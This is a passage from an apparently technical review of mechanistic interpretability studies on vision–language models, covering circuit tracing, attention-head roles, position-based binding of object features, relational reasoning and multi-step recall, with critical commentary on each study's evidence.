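Patching whole groups of positions shows where information matters, but not which features carry it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adapts a more detailed method from language models and applies it to Gemma-3-4B. The method has four steps.

1. Replace the feed-forward blocks. For each of the 34 blocks, the researchers trained a transcoder, a network that takes the block's input and imitates its output with a few features from a large dictionary. Each dictionary has about 164,000 features, of which at most 48 are active at a position. A sparse autoencoder only reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder reproduces what the block does to them.
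2. Freeze the nonlinear parts. The researchers run the model on one image and prompt, then hold the attention weights, normalisation factors and on-off states of the features at their values from that run. What remains is linear, so contributions to a feature simply add up.
3. Compute the edges. An edge shows how much one active feature contributes to another, or to a possible next word.
4. Simplify the graph. After removing weak edges, people look at the images and texts that activate each remaining feature most, group features that seem to do the same job, and add up the edges between groups. The result is the circuit.

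In words, the strength of an edge is the activity of the source feature multiplied by the effect that one unit of it has on the target. In symbols:

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t), where w(s→t) = d_sᵀ J e_t

Here a_s is the activity of source feature s, and d_s is the vector it adds to the residual stream. The matrix J describes how the frozen layers carry that vector to the target's position, and e_t is the direction that target feature t responds to. Suppose a "round planet" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a "Mars" feature, and a "blue surface" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of −0.4. The edges are 2 and −1.2, so together they add 0.8 to "Mars".

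Transcoders only approximate each block's output, so the researchers add nodes to the graph for the part they miss. Freezing attention is a more serious limitation for questions about reasoning. Much of the computation that answers the question about the red square may go into determining where to attend. The graph treats attention as fixed, so it can trace how "blue" reached the answer but can't explain why the model took the colour from that object.

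### Mars, a sum and six fingers

Yang and colleagues found that most features in Gemma's earlier layers responded either to visual content or to text. Features that combined a visual concept with its meaning appeared only from about layer 20. For a picture of Mars, for example, the circuit led from a general planet feature to more specific ones, and finally to a feature for both the word "Mars" and the planet's appearance. The same progression also included an association, in which planet features activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although the picture contained neither.

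The researchers then gave the model the prompt "This is the planet" with the picture of Mars. They suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and activated the ones they had found for Earth. The later features and the final output changed to Earth-related concepts. This shows that the middle features can influence the later ones as well as precede them. But naming a planet requires recognition, not a chain of reasoning, and a model that had memorised what each planet looks like could respond in the same way.

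Arithmetic on images comes closer to reasoning. When the model was given an image of an incomplete sum such as 1 + 2, its middle layers contained visual features for the result, 3. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model partly computes the sum in visual form. In their appendix, however, they suggest that a later group of features for mathematical operations does the addition, and they do not trace that step. They also acknowledge that it is hard to tell features that carry out a computation from features that represent its output. A "3" feature could be an intermediate step or the answer already computed elsewhere in the model.

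The clearest circuit in the paper is a shortcut. When shown a hand with six fingers, the model answered that it had five. The researchers found no feature for six, and the model gave "6" no more support than unrelated digits. A visual feature for a hand led to features for five and then to the answer. Vo and colleagues found the same kind of error with three-legged birds. The path runs from pixels to a hand to a number, so its features become more abstract with depth, but no step counts the fingers. The researchers did find features for groups of three objects in other pictures, so the model may be able to count in some cases.

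All of this evidence comes from one model and from hand-assembled circuits. The researchers ran the interventions on the version of Gemma with transcoders, not on the original, and judged the results by inspection instead of measuring success over many pictures. The attention maps they used to interpret visual features sometimes missed the relevant region.

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026) added some measurements in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, but on a model of the same family and size. They used transcoders to find the image patches that mattered most for a word in a caption. In their examples, removing those patches lowered the word's probability more than removing patches chosen with sparse autoencoders did. They also paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with irrelevant pictures. The traces showed hardly any links from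 the picture to the answer, which is reassuring. Removing patches had almost no effect either, but that is a weak test because no patch should matter for such a question.

They also tried to predict hallucinations from the shape of the traced graphs, using 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers. Their classifier ranked a random hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So the graphs contain a little information about when the model makes mistakes, but the classifier does not predict which wrong answer it will give.

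### Are there separate parts for separate skills?

If a model answers questions by combining steps, it might have components that specialise in particular steps. *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) looked for such components using a dataset called CogVision. GPT-4.1 split questions about images into subquestions and labelled each with one of eight functions, such as recognising basic visual features, recalling knowledge, mathematics or inference. People then checked and filtered the results, leaving 1,409 questions with 5,744 subquestions.

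The researchers trained probes on each attention head to identify the function of the current subquestion. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on fewer than 7% of heads. The researchers then suppressed the top 10% of heads for each function. In the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, accuracy on inference fell to 1%, compared with 85% when they suppressed the same number of random heads. On mathematics it fell to 0%, compared with 66%.

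Such a collapse shows that the heads are important, but the effect varied widely between models. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, suppressing the heads for high-level vision reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 54% to 7%, while the other five models changed by three points or less. Suppressing the mathematics heads reduced the accuracy of InternVL3-8B from 93% to 13% on arithmetic questions about rendered scenes, but InternVL3-2B improved from 20% to 29%. The paper's description of these results as a significant drop across all models is inconsistent with these figures.

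Jiang and colleagues also argue that the functions form a hierarchy. When they suppressed heads for early functions such as recalling facts, the model did worse on later subquestions about mathematics, inference and decisions. But the prompts for later subquestions included the model's own answers to earlier ones, so an early mistake could cause a later one through the written text even if the heads did not depend on each other. The dataset also supplied the steps, so the experiment cannot show that the model would take them when given only the full question.

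### When two sets of features seem to clash

Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether sets of useful features can be combined. The main model was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the questions were about coloured shapes on a grid. A probe at layer 21 identified which of seven question types the model was working on with 99% accuracy. This is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems, because the wording of a question usually reveals its type, as "How many navy triangles are there?" does for counting.

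Zhou used a sparse autoencoder to select one set of features that responded to particular question types and another that responded more to reasoning questions than to captioning. Strengthening the first set raised accuracy on test questions by 0.4 percentage points, but intervening on both sets together lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other, so skills do not combine like modules.

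The comparison changes two things at once. Each intervention multiplies the chosen features by a factor λ, which adds

Σ (λ − 1) · z_j · f_j

to the model's state, where z_j is the activity of feature j and f_j its direction. For the single set, λ was 2, which doubles the features. For the combined set, it was 0.5, which halves them. Zhou chose these values to make the two changes equally large, but they point in opposite directions. Accuracy may have fallen because the experiment weakened useful features, not because it combined them.

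Two further results point to problems with the interpretation. Halving the combined set changed 14.7% of the answers on the training questions, and so did a control with shuffled features, although the control lowered accuracy less. At layer 10, accuracy fell by 16 points even with λ = 1, which should change nothing according to the formula, so the procedure itself must have caused the drop, perhaps because the autoencoder does not reproduce the activations exactly. The study does show that setting the selected features to zero changes many answers (57% for the single set and 77% for both), but it provides little evidence about whether the model can combine skills.

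### Skills that partly come apart

Li and Li (2026), in *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models*, used more careful measures to study counting, position, size comparison and distance comparison in three VLMs. For each question, they edited the image so that the answer changed, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run on the edited image into the run on the original. They assigned a head to a skill if copying its output moved the model towards the new answer more strongly for that skill than for the others.

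The separability score is the share of a skill's answers that change when researchers intervene on that skill's heads, minus the largest such share for any other skill. Both shares are corrected for the effect of random heads. The score averaged 28 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 33 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 20 for Gemma-4-E4B, compared with 4, 14 and 6 for the best earlier method. So the skills have partly separate heads, although disabling the position heads in Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 damaged some other skill more than position.

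To see whether the skills combine, Li and Li used questions that need two of them, like "how many apples are on the left of the box?" They disabled the heads for both skills, H_A and H_B, and compared the result with disabling one set plus the same number of random heads, R:

composability = E(H_A and H_B) − max[E(H_A and R_B), E(H_B and R_A)]

where E is the share of answers that change from right to wrong. A positive score means that losing both sets does more damage than losing either one with random heads.

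| Skills needed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and size | 12.8 | 13.7 | 2.4 |
| Counting and position | 8.3 | 2.3 | −1.5 |
| Distance and size | −2.1 | 8.5 | 8.9 |

Most of the scores are positive, but they are small and depend on the model and the pair of skills. They also measure whether both sets of heads contribute, not whether one uses the other's result. A model could simply weigh separate clues from the counting heads and the position heads. To test whether counting uses the position result, researchers could change that result inside the model from "left" to "right" and check whether the model now gives the number of apples on the right.

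The study also shows that an apparent skill can easily be an effect of the answer format. In Qwen2.5-VL, heads selected using written-out options such as "4 people" had a separability of 40 on questions in that format, but only 7 when the model had to answer with a letter. Heads selected using both formats had a separability of 33 with written-out options, 15 with letters, and 11 on true-or-false questions, which were not used in the selection. Earlier studies that used only one format may therefore have found heads for writing numbers instead of heads for counting.

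### The studies against the four checks

The table lists results relevant to the four checks for evidence about a model's internals. A dash means that none of the results above are relevant to that check.

| Study | Beats a control | Targeted intervention | New combinations | Predicts errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | – | All predictions held in two of six tasks | – | – |
| Karki and colleagues | Yes, shuffled labels | – | Only a new format, from photographs to words | – |
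| Che and colleagues | – | Patching changed the count | Better counting of new objects after training | – |
| Yang and colleagues | – | Mars became Earth, judged by inspection | – | Explained one known error |
| Damianos and colleagues | Few links from irrelevant pictures | Removing patches affected the word | – | Weakly |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, random heads | Strong in some models only | – | – |
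| Zhou | Mixed | Combination and direction changed together | – | – |
| Li and Li | Yes, random heads | Mostly affected the intended skill | Partly, on questions that need two skills | – |

Karki and colleagues show that features grow more abstract with depth, but they show little about how a model uses that progression. The patching experiments on counting and on Mars go further by showing that earlier states influence later ones. Li and Li come closest to testing whether models combine skills, since they identified attention heads using questions that need one skill and then tested those heads on questions that need two. Even there, a model could reach the right answer by using two clues independently. Of these findings, only the six-finger circuit identifies in any detail the rule behind a particular answer, which was to answer "five" whenever the model detected a hand.

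## How do models keep track of which feature belongs to which object?

To find the object to the left of the red square, a model first has to find the red square, which requires binding "red" to "square". Compositional reasoning about a scene with several objects therefore depends on binding, which often fails. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), current vision models and VLMs are noticeably worse at identifying objects and their features when the objects are crowded together or share features. CLIP's trouble with swapped captions is one example of a binding failure. A model also has to bind features again for every picture, because the next one may pair red with a circle.

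### Tags for words

Language models face the same problem in text. Suppose a prompt says that the box holds a key and the jar holds a coin, then asks what the jar holds. Assouel and colleagues build on work by Feng and Steinhardt (2023), who found that language models keep such pairs apart with binding IDs. A binding ID is a vector that works like a numbered tag, and the model adds the same one to both words in a pair:

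- box + tag 0, key + tag 0
- jar + tag 1, coin + tag 1

The tag does not depend on the words, so the jar would have tag 1 even if it held a stamp. When researchers change the tags, the model makes predictable mistakes, such as answering that the jar holds the key.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a strict way to test this. The researchers subtract the average vector for one tag at the word the question asks about, add the average vector for the other tag, and check whether the model gives the other pair's answer. They estimate the averages from half of the words and test them on the other half, so success cannot depend on particular words. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports a related mechanism for abstract patterns, in which a language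 model turns words into symbol-like variables, works on those, and turns the result back into words.

### Place first, colour second

Assouel and colleagues looked for something similar in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave it a picture and an unfinished caption that left out one object. For a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, the caption might be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the model should continue with "blue".

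When the model was shown pictures of six objects, its states at the last word of the caption grouped by the missing object's location around layers 19 and 20. From about layer 23, they grouped by the object's colour and shape. This suggests that the model first finds the location and then uses it to look up the features, but the same order could arise in other ways.

To test the idea, the researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads at the last word with those from a run on a second picture with the same caption. They used two kinds of second picture, and the table shows how patching a head should affect the answer in each case.

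| Second picture | If the head carries the place | If the head carries the features |
|---|---|---|
| Blue circle left, red square right | "red" | "blue" (no change) |
| Red square left, green triangle right | "blue" (no change) | "green" |

In the first row, the missing object is still the blue circle, but it is on the left. A head that carries "left" into the original run should make the model describe the object on the left there, the red square. In the second row, the position is the same and only the features differ.

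They measured the effect with a causal mediation score. Let c be the original run, c* the patched run, a the original answer and a* the answer the patch should produce. M(c)[a] is the logit of answer a, the model's raw score for it before it turns scores into probabilities:

s = (M(c*)[a*] − M(c*)[a]) − (M(c)[a*] − M(c)[a])

Suppose "blue" scores 10 and "red" scores 6 in the original run, and patching a head changes these to 7 and 9. Then s = (9 − 7) − (6 − 10) = 6. If patching a head doesn't change the gap between the two scores, s = 0.

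Heads that carried the place were mostly in layers 18–21, and heads that carried the features were in layers 21–27. The feature heads attended mainly to the image patches of the missing object. The place heads attended to the caption's words for the object mentioned just before, because the model has to track which place the caption has already covered to avoid naming the red square twice.

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper therefore adds an earlier stage, and describes the whole process in three steps:

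1. At the words "red square", heads in layers 12–16 match the description to the picture and retrieve the square's place.
2. At the last word, heads in layers 18–19 select the place of the object still to be described.
3. Heads in layers 20–27 use that place to fetch the object's colour and shape.

The researchers call a model's internal signal for an object's place a position ID. In the Qwen models, it mostly records where an object is relative to the others. When the researchers moved a two-by-two block of objects around a larger grid, the object in the centre of the grid kept its absolute place but changed its position within the block, and its position ID changed accordingly. The LLaVA models showed this less clearly.

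### Swapping the keys

An attention head compares a query vector from the position that is collecting information with a key vector from every other position, and gives a larger weight to closer matches. If the heads in the last step find an object by its location, the keys of the object's patches should encode that location.

Assouel and colleagues tested this with pictures of four objects in a two-by-two grid and the prompt "In this image, the color of the [shape] is". For two places A and B, they computed the average difference between the keys over many images:

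D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from those of the object at B. This should make the model fetch the colour of the wrong object, even though the picture and the question stayed the same. When they did this in layers 21–28, the model named the other object's colour in 93–99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The swap was far less effective in earlier layers, or when applied to all layers at once.

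This is good evidence for chaining, because the final answer changed to match the altered intermediate result. But the chain is short, each step is a lookup, and the task doesn't require working out a relation such as "left of".

The later version covers seven models and more realistic scenes. The researchers used rendered pictures of two coloured animals on a beach, in a desert or in a museum. When they replaced one position ID with the other, the models switched animals more than 79% of the time at every step. This somewhat overstates the effect, because they tried many intervention strengths and numbers of attention heads and reported the best combination for each model.

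They also asked the models a question much like the one about the red square, "what is the color of the object that is directly left of" some other object. They added the position ID for the correct object's place, taken from the caption task, and accuracy improved in the five models that had room to improve. So the last step, fetching the colour, can use the same signal in both tasks. But the researchers supplied the correct place themselves, so this experiment does not show whether or how the models work out "left of".

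### When objects share features

Position IDs also help explain some binding errors. Assouel and colleagues compared pictures in which every object had its own colour and shape with pictures in which the objects shared a few colours and shapes. When objects shared features, the models made more mistakes, and their states encoded position more weakly at the caption's words and at the last word.

To test whether the weak signal caused the mistakes, the researchers averaged each place's signal over pictures with distinct features and inserted the result into runs on pictures with shared features. For Qwen2-VL-7B, they replaced the whole state at layer 18, while for the other models they replaced only the outputs of the heads that select a place. The table combines the results from both versions of the paper, in percent, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

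| Model | Distinct features | Shared features | Shared, with inserted signal | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 9 objects | 99 | 89 | 94 | 50 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 16 objects | 79 | 59 | 70 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2 | 69.0 | 80.1 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 51.2 | 62.3 | 29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0 | 41.2 | 51.6 | 31 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3 | 27.5 | 32.1 | 11 |

Inserting a clearer signal for the correct place prevented some errors, but most of the gap remained. If choosing the place were the only step that failed, the gap should have nearly closed. Either the inserted signal was a poor substitute, or other steps, such as fetching the features, also fail. The paper's claim that binding errors "can be traced directly" to failures in these mechanisms is stronger than these results support.

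Haputhanthri and colleagues found a likely reason why Qwen2.5-VL-7B mixes up which feature belongs to which object. When the model searched for a target such as a green T among other coloured letters, it attended mainly to letters that shared a feature with the target, such as a green L or a red T, and less to letters that shared none. A model that finds "red square" by matching features will partly match every red thing and every square, so it may retrieve a mix of their locations.

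### Where the signal of place comes from

Assouel and colleagues showed that the language model uses position IDs, but did not show which part of the VLM creates them. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) investigated where they come from. Its main pictures had three objects in a row or column, and the questions were about an object to one side of another. The study tested five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families.

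In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the state at the last word gave much the same results as before. It had no effect up to layer 19. In layers 20–22 it transferred the place, so the model named the colour at that place in the original picture. From layer 23 on, it transferred the colour itself.

They then looked at the vectors that the image encoder passes to the language model. Probes trained on the patches of objects could tell the first, second and third object apart almost perfectly. The same probes also classified the empty background consistently, dividing it into strips. For example, they labeled patches above and below the left object as "left".

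To test whether the model uses the strips, the researchers swapped the vectors on the left and right between two pictures, while keeping the colours the same. Swapping only the patches that showed objects did not reliably change the answer, but swapping the whole strips switched it to the object on the other side. The whole-strip swap worked with the encoder's output and in the language model up to about layer 24.

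The language model can also work out the order of the objects itself. To remove the encoder's signal, Cui and colleagues replaced each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty picture. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the objects' patches now did change the answer, in layers 11–20, so the language model stores the order in those patches. The researchers conclude that the encoder is the main source of this information and the language model provides a backup.

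These findings seem at odds with the key-swapping experiment, in which changing only the objects' patches worked nearly every time in the same model. However, Assouel and colleagues altered only the keys, in the late layers that fetch features, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced the patches' whole vectors. The question in Assouel and colleagues' experiment also named the object instead of asking for its neighbour. Perhaps the model uses the strips to work out which object is on the left and the object's own patches to read its colour, but neither study tests this.

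Some binding may also take place in the visual part of a model when that part has access to the question. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* describes a vision transformer trained with language as an additional input. Its middle layers separated scenes that contained the object mentioned in the question from scenes that didn't, and a later stage located the object. Ordinary image encoders do not receive the question, so this result shows what such a network can learn but doesn't establish how current VLMs divide binding between their vision and language components.

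### Strengthening the signal in photographs

Cui and colleagues also tested their account on 2,687 COCO photographs with questions about left, right, above and below. Adding their probes' learned directions to every image patch corrected 40% of the wrong answers from Gemma-3-4B and 54% of those from Qwen2-VL-2B. Adding random directions corrected 10% and 13%, respectively.

They chose the strength of the change separately for each question, which makes success easier, but the random directions had the same advantage. The gains also persisted when they set the strength on one group of questions and tested it on another. The overall accuracies, which rose from 53% to 72% for Gemma and from 60% to 82% for Qwen, are less reliable. Each new figure is exactly the old accuracy plus the corrected failures, so it seems to leave out any answers that the change turned from right to wrong.

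It is also unclear why the method works. As the paper describes it, every patch receives the same added vectors, so the vectors themselves do not mark any patch as being on the left. They may make later layers more sensitive to existing differences in position. Directions learned from horizontal arrangements corrected 33% of the failures on vertical questions, almost as many as directions learned from vertical ones (35%). Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared code for order, but it could also mean that the added vectors help with spatial questions more generally.

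### One object at a time

People avoid binding errors in a crowded display by attending to one object after another. Some VLMs can do something similar by pointing, or writing down each object's coordinates before answering. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied this in Molmo-7B, a model its developers had trained to point.

As the model wrote an object's coordinates, its attention concentrated on that object, most closely in layer 19, although nobody had directly trained the attention to do this. When the researchers replaced the attention for one object with the attention for another, the model wrote the second object's coordinates. The heads responsible were also in layer 19.

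When the researchers made the model jump ahead, for example from object 2 to object 5, it went on to object 6 and never returned to the objects it had skipped. When they sent it back from object 5 to object 2, it returned to object 5 and continued from there instead of counting again from object 2. The model therefore seems to follow a fixed order and keep track of how far it has got, which is more than associating a picture with a number.

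The team then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly and another to point first. In one task, the model had to find a target among 50 letters. Every training picture that contained a target contained exactly one. Both versions learned this task almost perfectly, but only the pointing version still worked when pictures contained more than one target. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut, such as detecting a statistical trace that a single odd letter leaves in the picture.

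In a counting task, the training pictures had up to ten objects and the test pictures had 11–15. The direct version fell to 0% on the test pictures, while the pointing version did well. This comparison is less clear, because the direct version had never given an answer above ten during training and may have learned not to. The pointing version also received the colour, shape and coordinates of every object as training targets, which is much more information than a single number.

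### Position as a shortcut

In *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026), using position to bind features is a shortcut, although it has looked like a good method so far. The study began with the unexpected observation that language models given additional training on images sometimes did better on text-only tasks.

To study this, they trained a small 12-layer transformer on a task with two lists. The first pairs colours with shapes, and the second pairs shapes with items:

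- red circle, green triangle
- circle: item a, triangle: item b
- Which item goes with red?

The model has to find the circle first and then item a. It was trained on lists of up to eight objects and reached perfect accuracy on new lists of that length. On longer lists, with up to 32 objects, its average accuracy was 37.2%.

The researchers then continued training the same model with pictures of the coloured shapes in place of the first list. A frozen, pretrained image encoder turned the pictures into vectors. Finally, they trained the model on a mixture of 80% text and 20% images. The training examples still never contained more than eight objects, but the model's accuracy on longer text lists was now 69.5%.

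To find out what had changed, they built pairs of inputs on which two strategies lead to different answers, and patched activations from one input into the other. Binding by position means finding that red is in the first pair and taking the shape from that pair. Binding by content means finding the shape whose vector also contains "red", wherever it is. In the last layer, the text-trained model relied almost entirely on position, and the image-trained model mostly on content.

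Matching by position works perfectly for lists of up to eight pairs, but the model never has to learn what a ninth or twentieth position looks like. Matching by content does not involve counting. Buzeta and colleagues suggest that images force the shift from position to content because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image, so its location does not help to answer the question. This is plausible, but their experiments compare text with images as a whole and do not isolate the effect of varying an object's location.

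Another possible explanation is that the model improved because it had trained on longer sequences, since an image produces many more tokens than a short list. To test this, the researchers inserted noise tokens, which the model cannot attend to, between the pairs in the text.

| Training | Accuracy on longer lists (%) | Standard error | Main strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2 | 4.0 | Position |
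| Text with noise tokens | 57.5 | 6.8 | Position, slightly more content |
| Images, then both | 69.5 | 3.3 | Content |
| Images and noise tokens | 83.6 | 2.1 | Content |

The researchers conclude that longer sequences cannot explain the whole benefit of images. The 12-point difference between the second and third rows is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so it is fairly weak evidence on its own. The change in strategy is stronger evidence. However, noise tokens improved the text-only model by 20 points even though it still bound mainly by position, so changing strategy is evidently not the only way to do better on longer lists.

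### Language models and their visual versions

Buzeta and colleagues looked for the same change in three generations of Qwen models, each with a text version and a VLM. In the harder of two text tasks, the prompt lists who lives in which city and who likes which food, then asks, for example, which city the person who likes oranges lives in. The last two columns give the ratio of content-based to position-based binding.

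| Generation | Accuracy, text model (%) | Accuracy, VLM (%) | Ratio, text model | Ratio, VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6 | 30.8 | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5 | 39.9 | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2 | 63.5 | 1.82 | 2.46 |

When asked directly where a named person lives, which is an easier task, the VLMs were ahead by only 0.2 to 1.7 points. All three VLMs rely on content more than their text versions do, and Qwen3 shows both the largest shift toward content and the largest gain in accuracy. The other two pairs don't follow this pattern. The ratio rose more in Qwen2 than in Qwen2.5, but accuracy hardly changed in Qwen2 and rose by five points in Qwen2.5. Developers also trained the VLMs further on large mixtures of data, and three pairs of models are too few to separate the effect of that training from the effect of exposure to images.

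### How symbol-like is an index?

The two groups use "symbolic" in nearly opposite senses. Assouel and colleagues call position IDs symbol-like because they do not depend on an object's content. Buzeta and colleagues use "symbolic" for binding by content, and treat "the shape in the first pair" as the shortcut. But "first pair" is very close to a binding ID, because it works for any colour and any shape.

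Whether position is a general mechanism or a shortcut depends on what changes between training and testing:

| What is new in the test | Binding by position | Binding by content |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs of colour and shape | Works | Works if the features are familiar |
| More objects than in training | Tends to fail | Works |
| Several objects with the same colour | Works once the model has found the place | Tends to confuse them |

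In the lists, a colour must occur only once for the question to have a single answer, so content reliably identifies the item. Content is not reliable in a picture with two red objects, but the objects still have different positions. A VLM needs both content and position, since it has to match "red square" to the picture by content before it has a position to use.

Position IDs are close to variables in a computer program, which can hold any value without affecting how well the program can find it. The same signal refers to whatever is at a given place, and models use it for more than one task. But the signal gets weaker when objects share features, so it isn't fully independent of content. A hierarchical computation with many levels would also need position IDs that can stand for the result of an earlier combination, such as "the group of objects to the left of the square", and these experiments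 don't show that they can.

Transformers receive position information as part of their input, so one could also object that place is hardly an abstraction the model discovers. Assouel and colleagues reply that the architecture does not specify how to group an object's patches, or how to retrieve one place, select another and use it to fetch features. They leave open how much the design of attention, with its separate keys and values, encourages models to learn these operations.

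### Relations or cues in the question?

Binding picks out the red square, but answering the question also requires finding what is to its left. *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs* (Ravi Shankar Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues, 2026), a class project at ETH Zurich, tests whether Qwen3-VL-4B uses such relations or cues in the wording. The researchers generated pictures of two to five coloured shapes, some joined by arrows, with multiple-choice questions. They then made a second version of each picture with one randomly chosen shape or relation removed.

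| Question about | Original pictures (%) | One element removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of shapes | 96.7 | 74.1 |
| Whether a shape is present | 80.6 | 82.5 |
| Whether a colour is present | 96.8 | 97.4 |
| Whether a coloured shape is present | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Which objects are connected | 51.2 | 50.3 |
| Where an arrow points | 92.1 | 76.4 |
| Position of one shape relative to another | 61.8 | 64.5 |

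The model was clearly worse at relative position than at recognising coloured shapes. It did well on questions about the direction of arrows, which name both shapes and so leave few possible answers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model benefits from cues in the text. But guessing between the two named shapes would give about 50% accuracy, so the model must also have used the arrow, unless the order of the names reveals the answer.

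The paper's abstract says that the model combines real visual reasoning with shortcuts. Its conclusion goes much further and denies that VLMs have true visual understanding, mainly because accuracy on several kinds of question hardly changed when an element was missing. This result can't show that the model "bypasses" vision, because the study removed a random element, not the one the question was about. If a picture loses a triangle and the question is about a square, a model that uses the picture perfectly will give the same answer as before.

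The probe results are also evidence against this conclusion. The researchers trained the probes on attention maps averaged over all heads. The probes were close to chance at identifying the direction of arrows, which the model got right 92% of the time, but fairly good at identifying which objects were connected, which the model got right only half the time. They evidently missed the information the model used to judge direction, and found information about connections that it didn't use well.

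*Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test because matching by relation and matching by appearance lead to different answers. VLMs saw two pictures with the same made-up label, both with a pattern such as small, large, small. The models then chose which of two new pictures deserved the label. One had the same pattern with new objects, and the other reused the earlier objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the picture with the same pattern every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 43% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32%.

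These figures may overstate how well the models recognize the pattern. By the researchers' definitions, all objects within a labelled picture have the same shape, as do those in the picture with the matching pattern, while the picture that reuses old objects mixes shapes. A model could therefore always choose correctly by picking the picture with a single shape, without using the sizes. Sharing a shape is also a relation, but a much simpler one than the full pattern.

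In Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, early layers represented pictures with shared objects as most similar, while later layers did so for pictures with the same pattern. In Gemma-4-26B, patching identified a head in layer 12 that favoured familiar objects and a head in layer 28 that favoured the pattern. The layer 28 head may only pass on the chosen letter, however, because the patched runs differed in whether the matching picture was A or B. Disabling the three strongest pattern heads reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance and lowered accuracy on ARC-AGI-1 more than disabling three random heads did, which suggests that these heads matter. But the model still scored 100% without them when it wrote out its reasoning, so it has another way to reach the answer.

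### Position IDs against the four checks

The evidence for position IDs is strongest on targeted intervention, one of the four checks on claims about a model's internals. Swapping keys changes the model's answer to a specific other colour, which is much more informative than a drop in accuracy. When Assouel and colleagues disabled the 250 heads in Qwen2.5-VL-32B that scored highest for binding, accuracy on a counting task fell to 0%. It stayed near 70% when they disabled the 500 that scored lowest. The head experiment is weaker evidence, because the lowest-scoring heads may do little on any task, and losing a tenth of its heads, especially the most active ones, could disrupt a model in many ways. Disabling random heads would have been a fairer comparison.

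Controls matter most for the probes. An image encoder receives the position of every patch as input, so a probe might be able to read an object's location even from an untrained encoder. The near-perfect probe results of Cui and colleagues are therefore weak evidence without the strip swaps and the comparison with random directions.

The best evidence that the signal works for new combinations is that it transfers between sets of images. Directions that Cui and colleagues learned from simple photographs of paired household objects corrected 48% of the failures on COCO, compared with 47% for directions learned from COCO itself. A signal tied to particular objects would not transfer so well. However, nobody knows which pairs of features appeared in the VLMs' original training data.

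The position-ID explanation is still least developed in predicting errors. Models make more mistakes on the kinds of picture where the position signal is weak, and strengthening the signal prevents some of them. A closer test would check, for individual mistakes, whether the wrong colour belongs to the object at the position the model retrieved. If it usually did, position IDs would explain which errors a model makes as well as when it makes more of them.

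## Can models combine what they see with what they know in several steps?

A model can answer the question about the red square from the picture alone, but other questions also require a fact from its training. If we show a VLM a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier and ask which country it is in, the model can recognise the glacier and then recall that it is in Argentina, which is hierarchical reasoning with two steps. A shortcut is possible here too, because an Argentine flag, or perhaps just the landscape, could suggest the country directly.

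A model can recognize a glacier in a picture and recall its country within one forward pass, a single trip through its layers, and answer "Argentina" immediately. It can also write "This is the Perito Moreno Glacier" first. Each new word takes another forward pass, so the model can then use the written name to recall the country, as it would for a question without a picture.

Research on hidden reasoning steps began with text. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) gave LLaMA-2 models prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the model must first work out that the singer is Stevie Wonder. In prompts like this, mentioning the singer's own song instead of someone else's strengthened the internal signal for the singer's name in about 70% of cases. Artificially strengthening that signal brought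 the answer closer to the one for the direct prompt, such as "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", in about 60%. Both effects occurred in about 40% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Larger models were better at the first step but not the second.

### The same question with a name or a photograph

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, tested 14 VLMs on questions about things pictured in Wikipedia. They first asked each VLM to name the pictured thing and dropped the question if the VLM got the name wrong. They then compared its answers on 1,000 remaining questions with those of a language model that received the name in words. For most VLMs, this was the language model the VLM was built from. Models such as GPT-4o, which learned from images and text together from the start, have no separate language model, so the same model answered both the image and the text versions.

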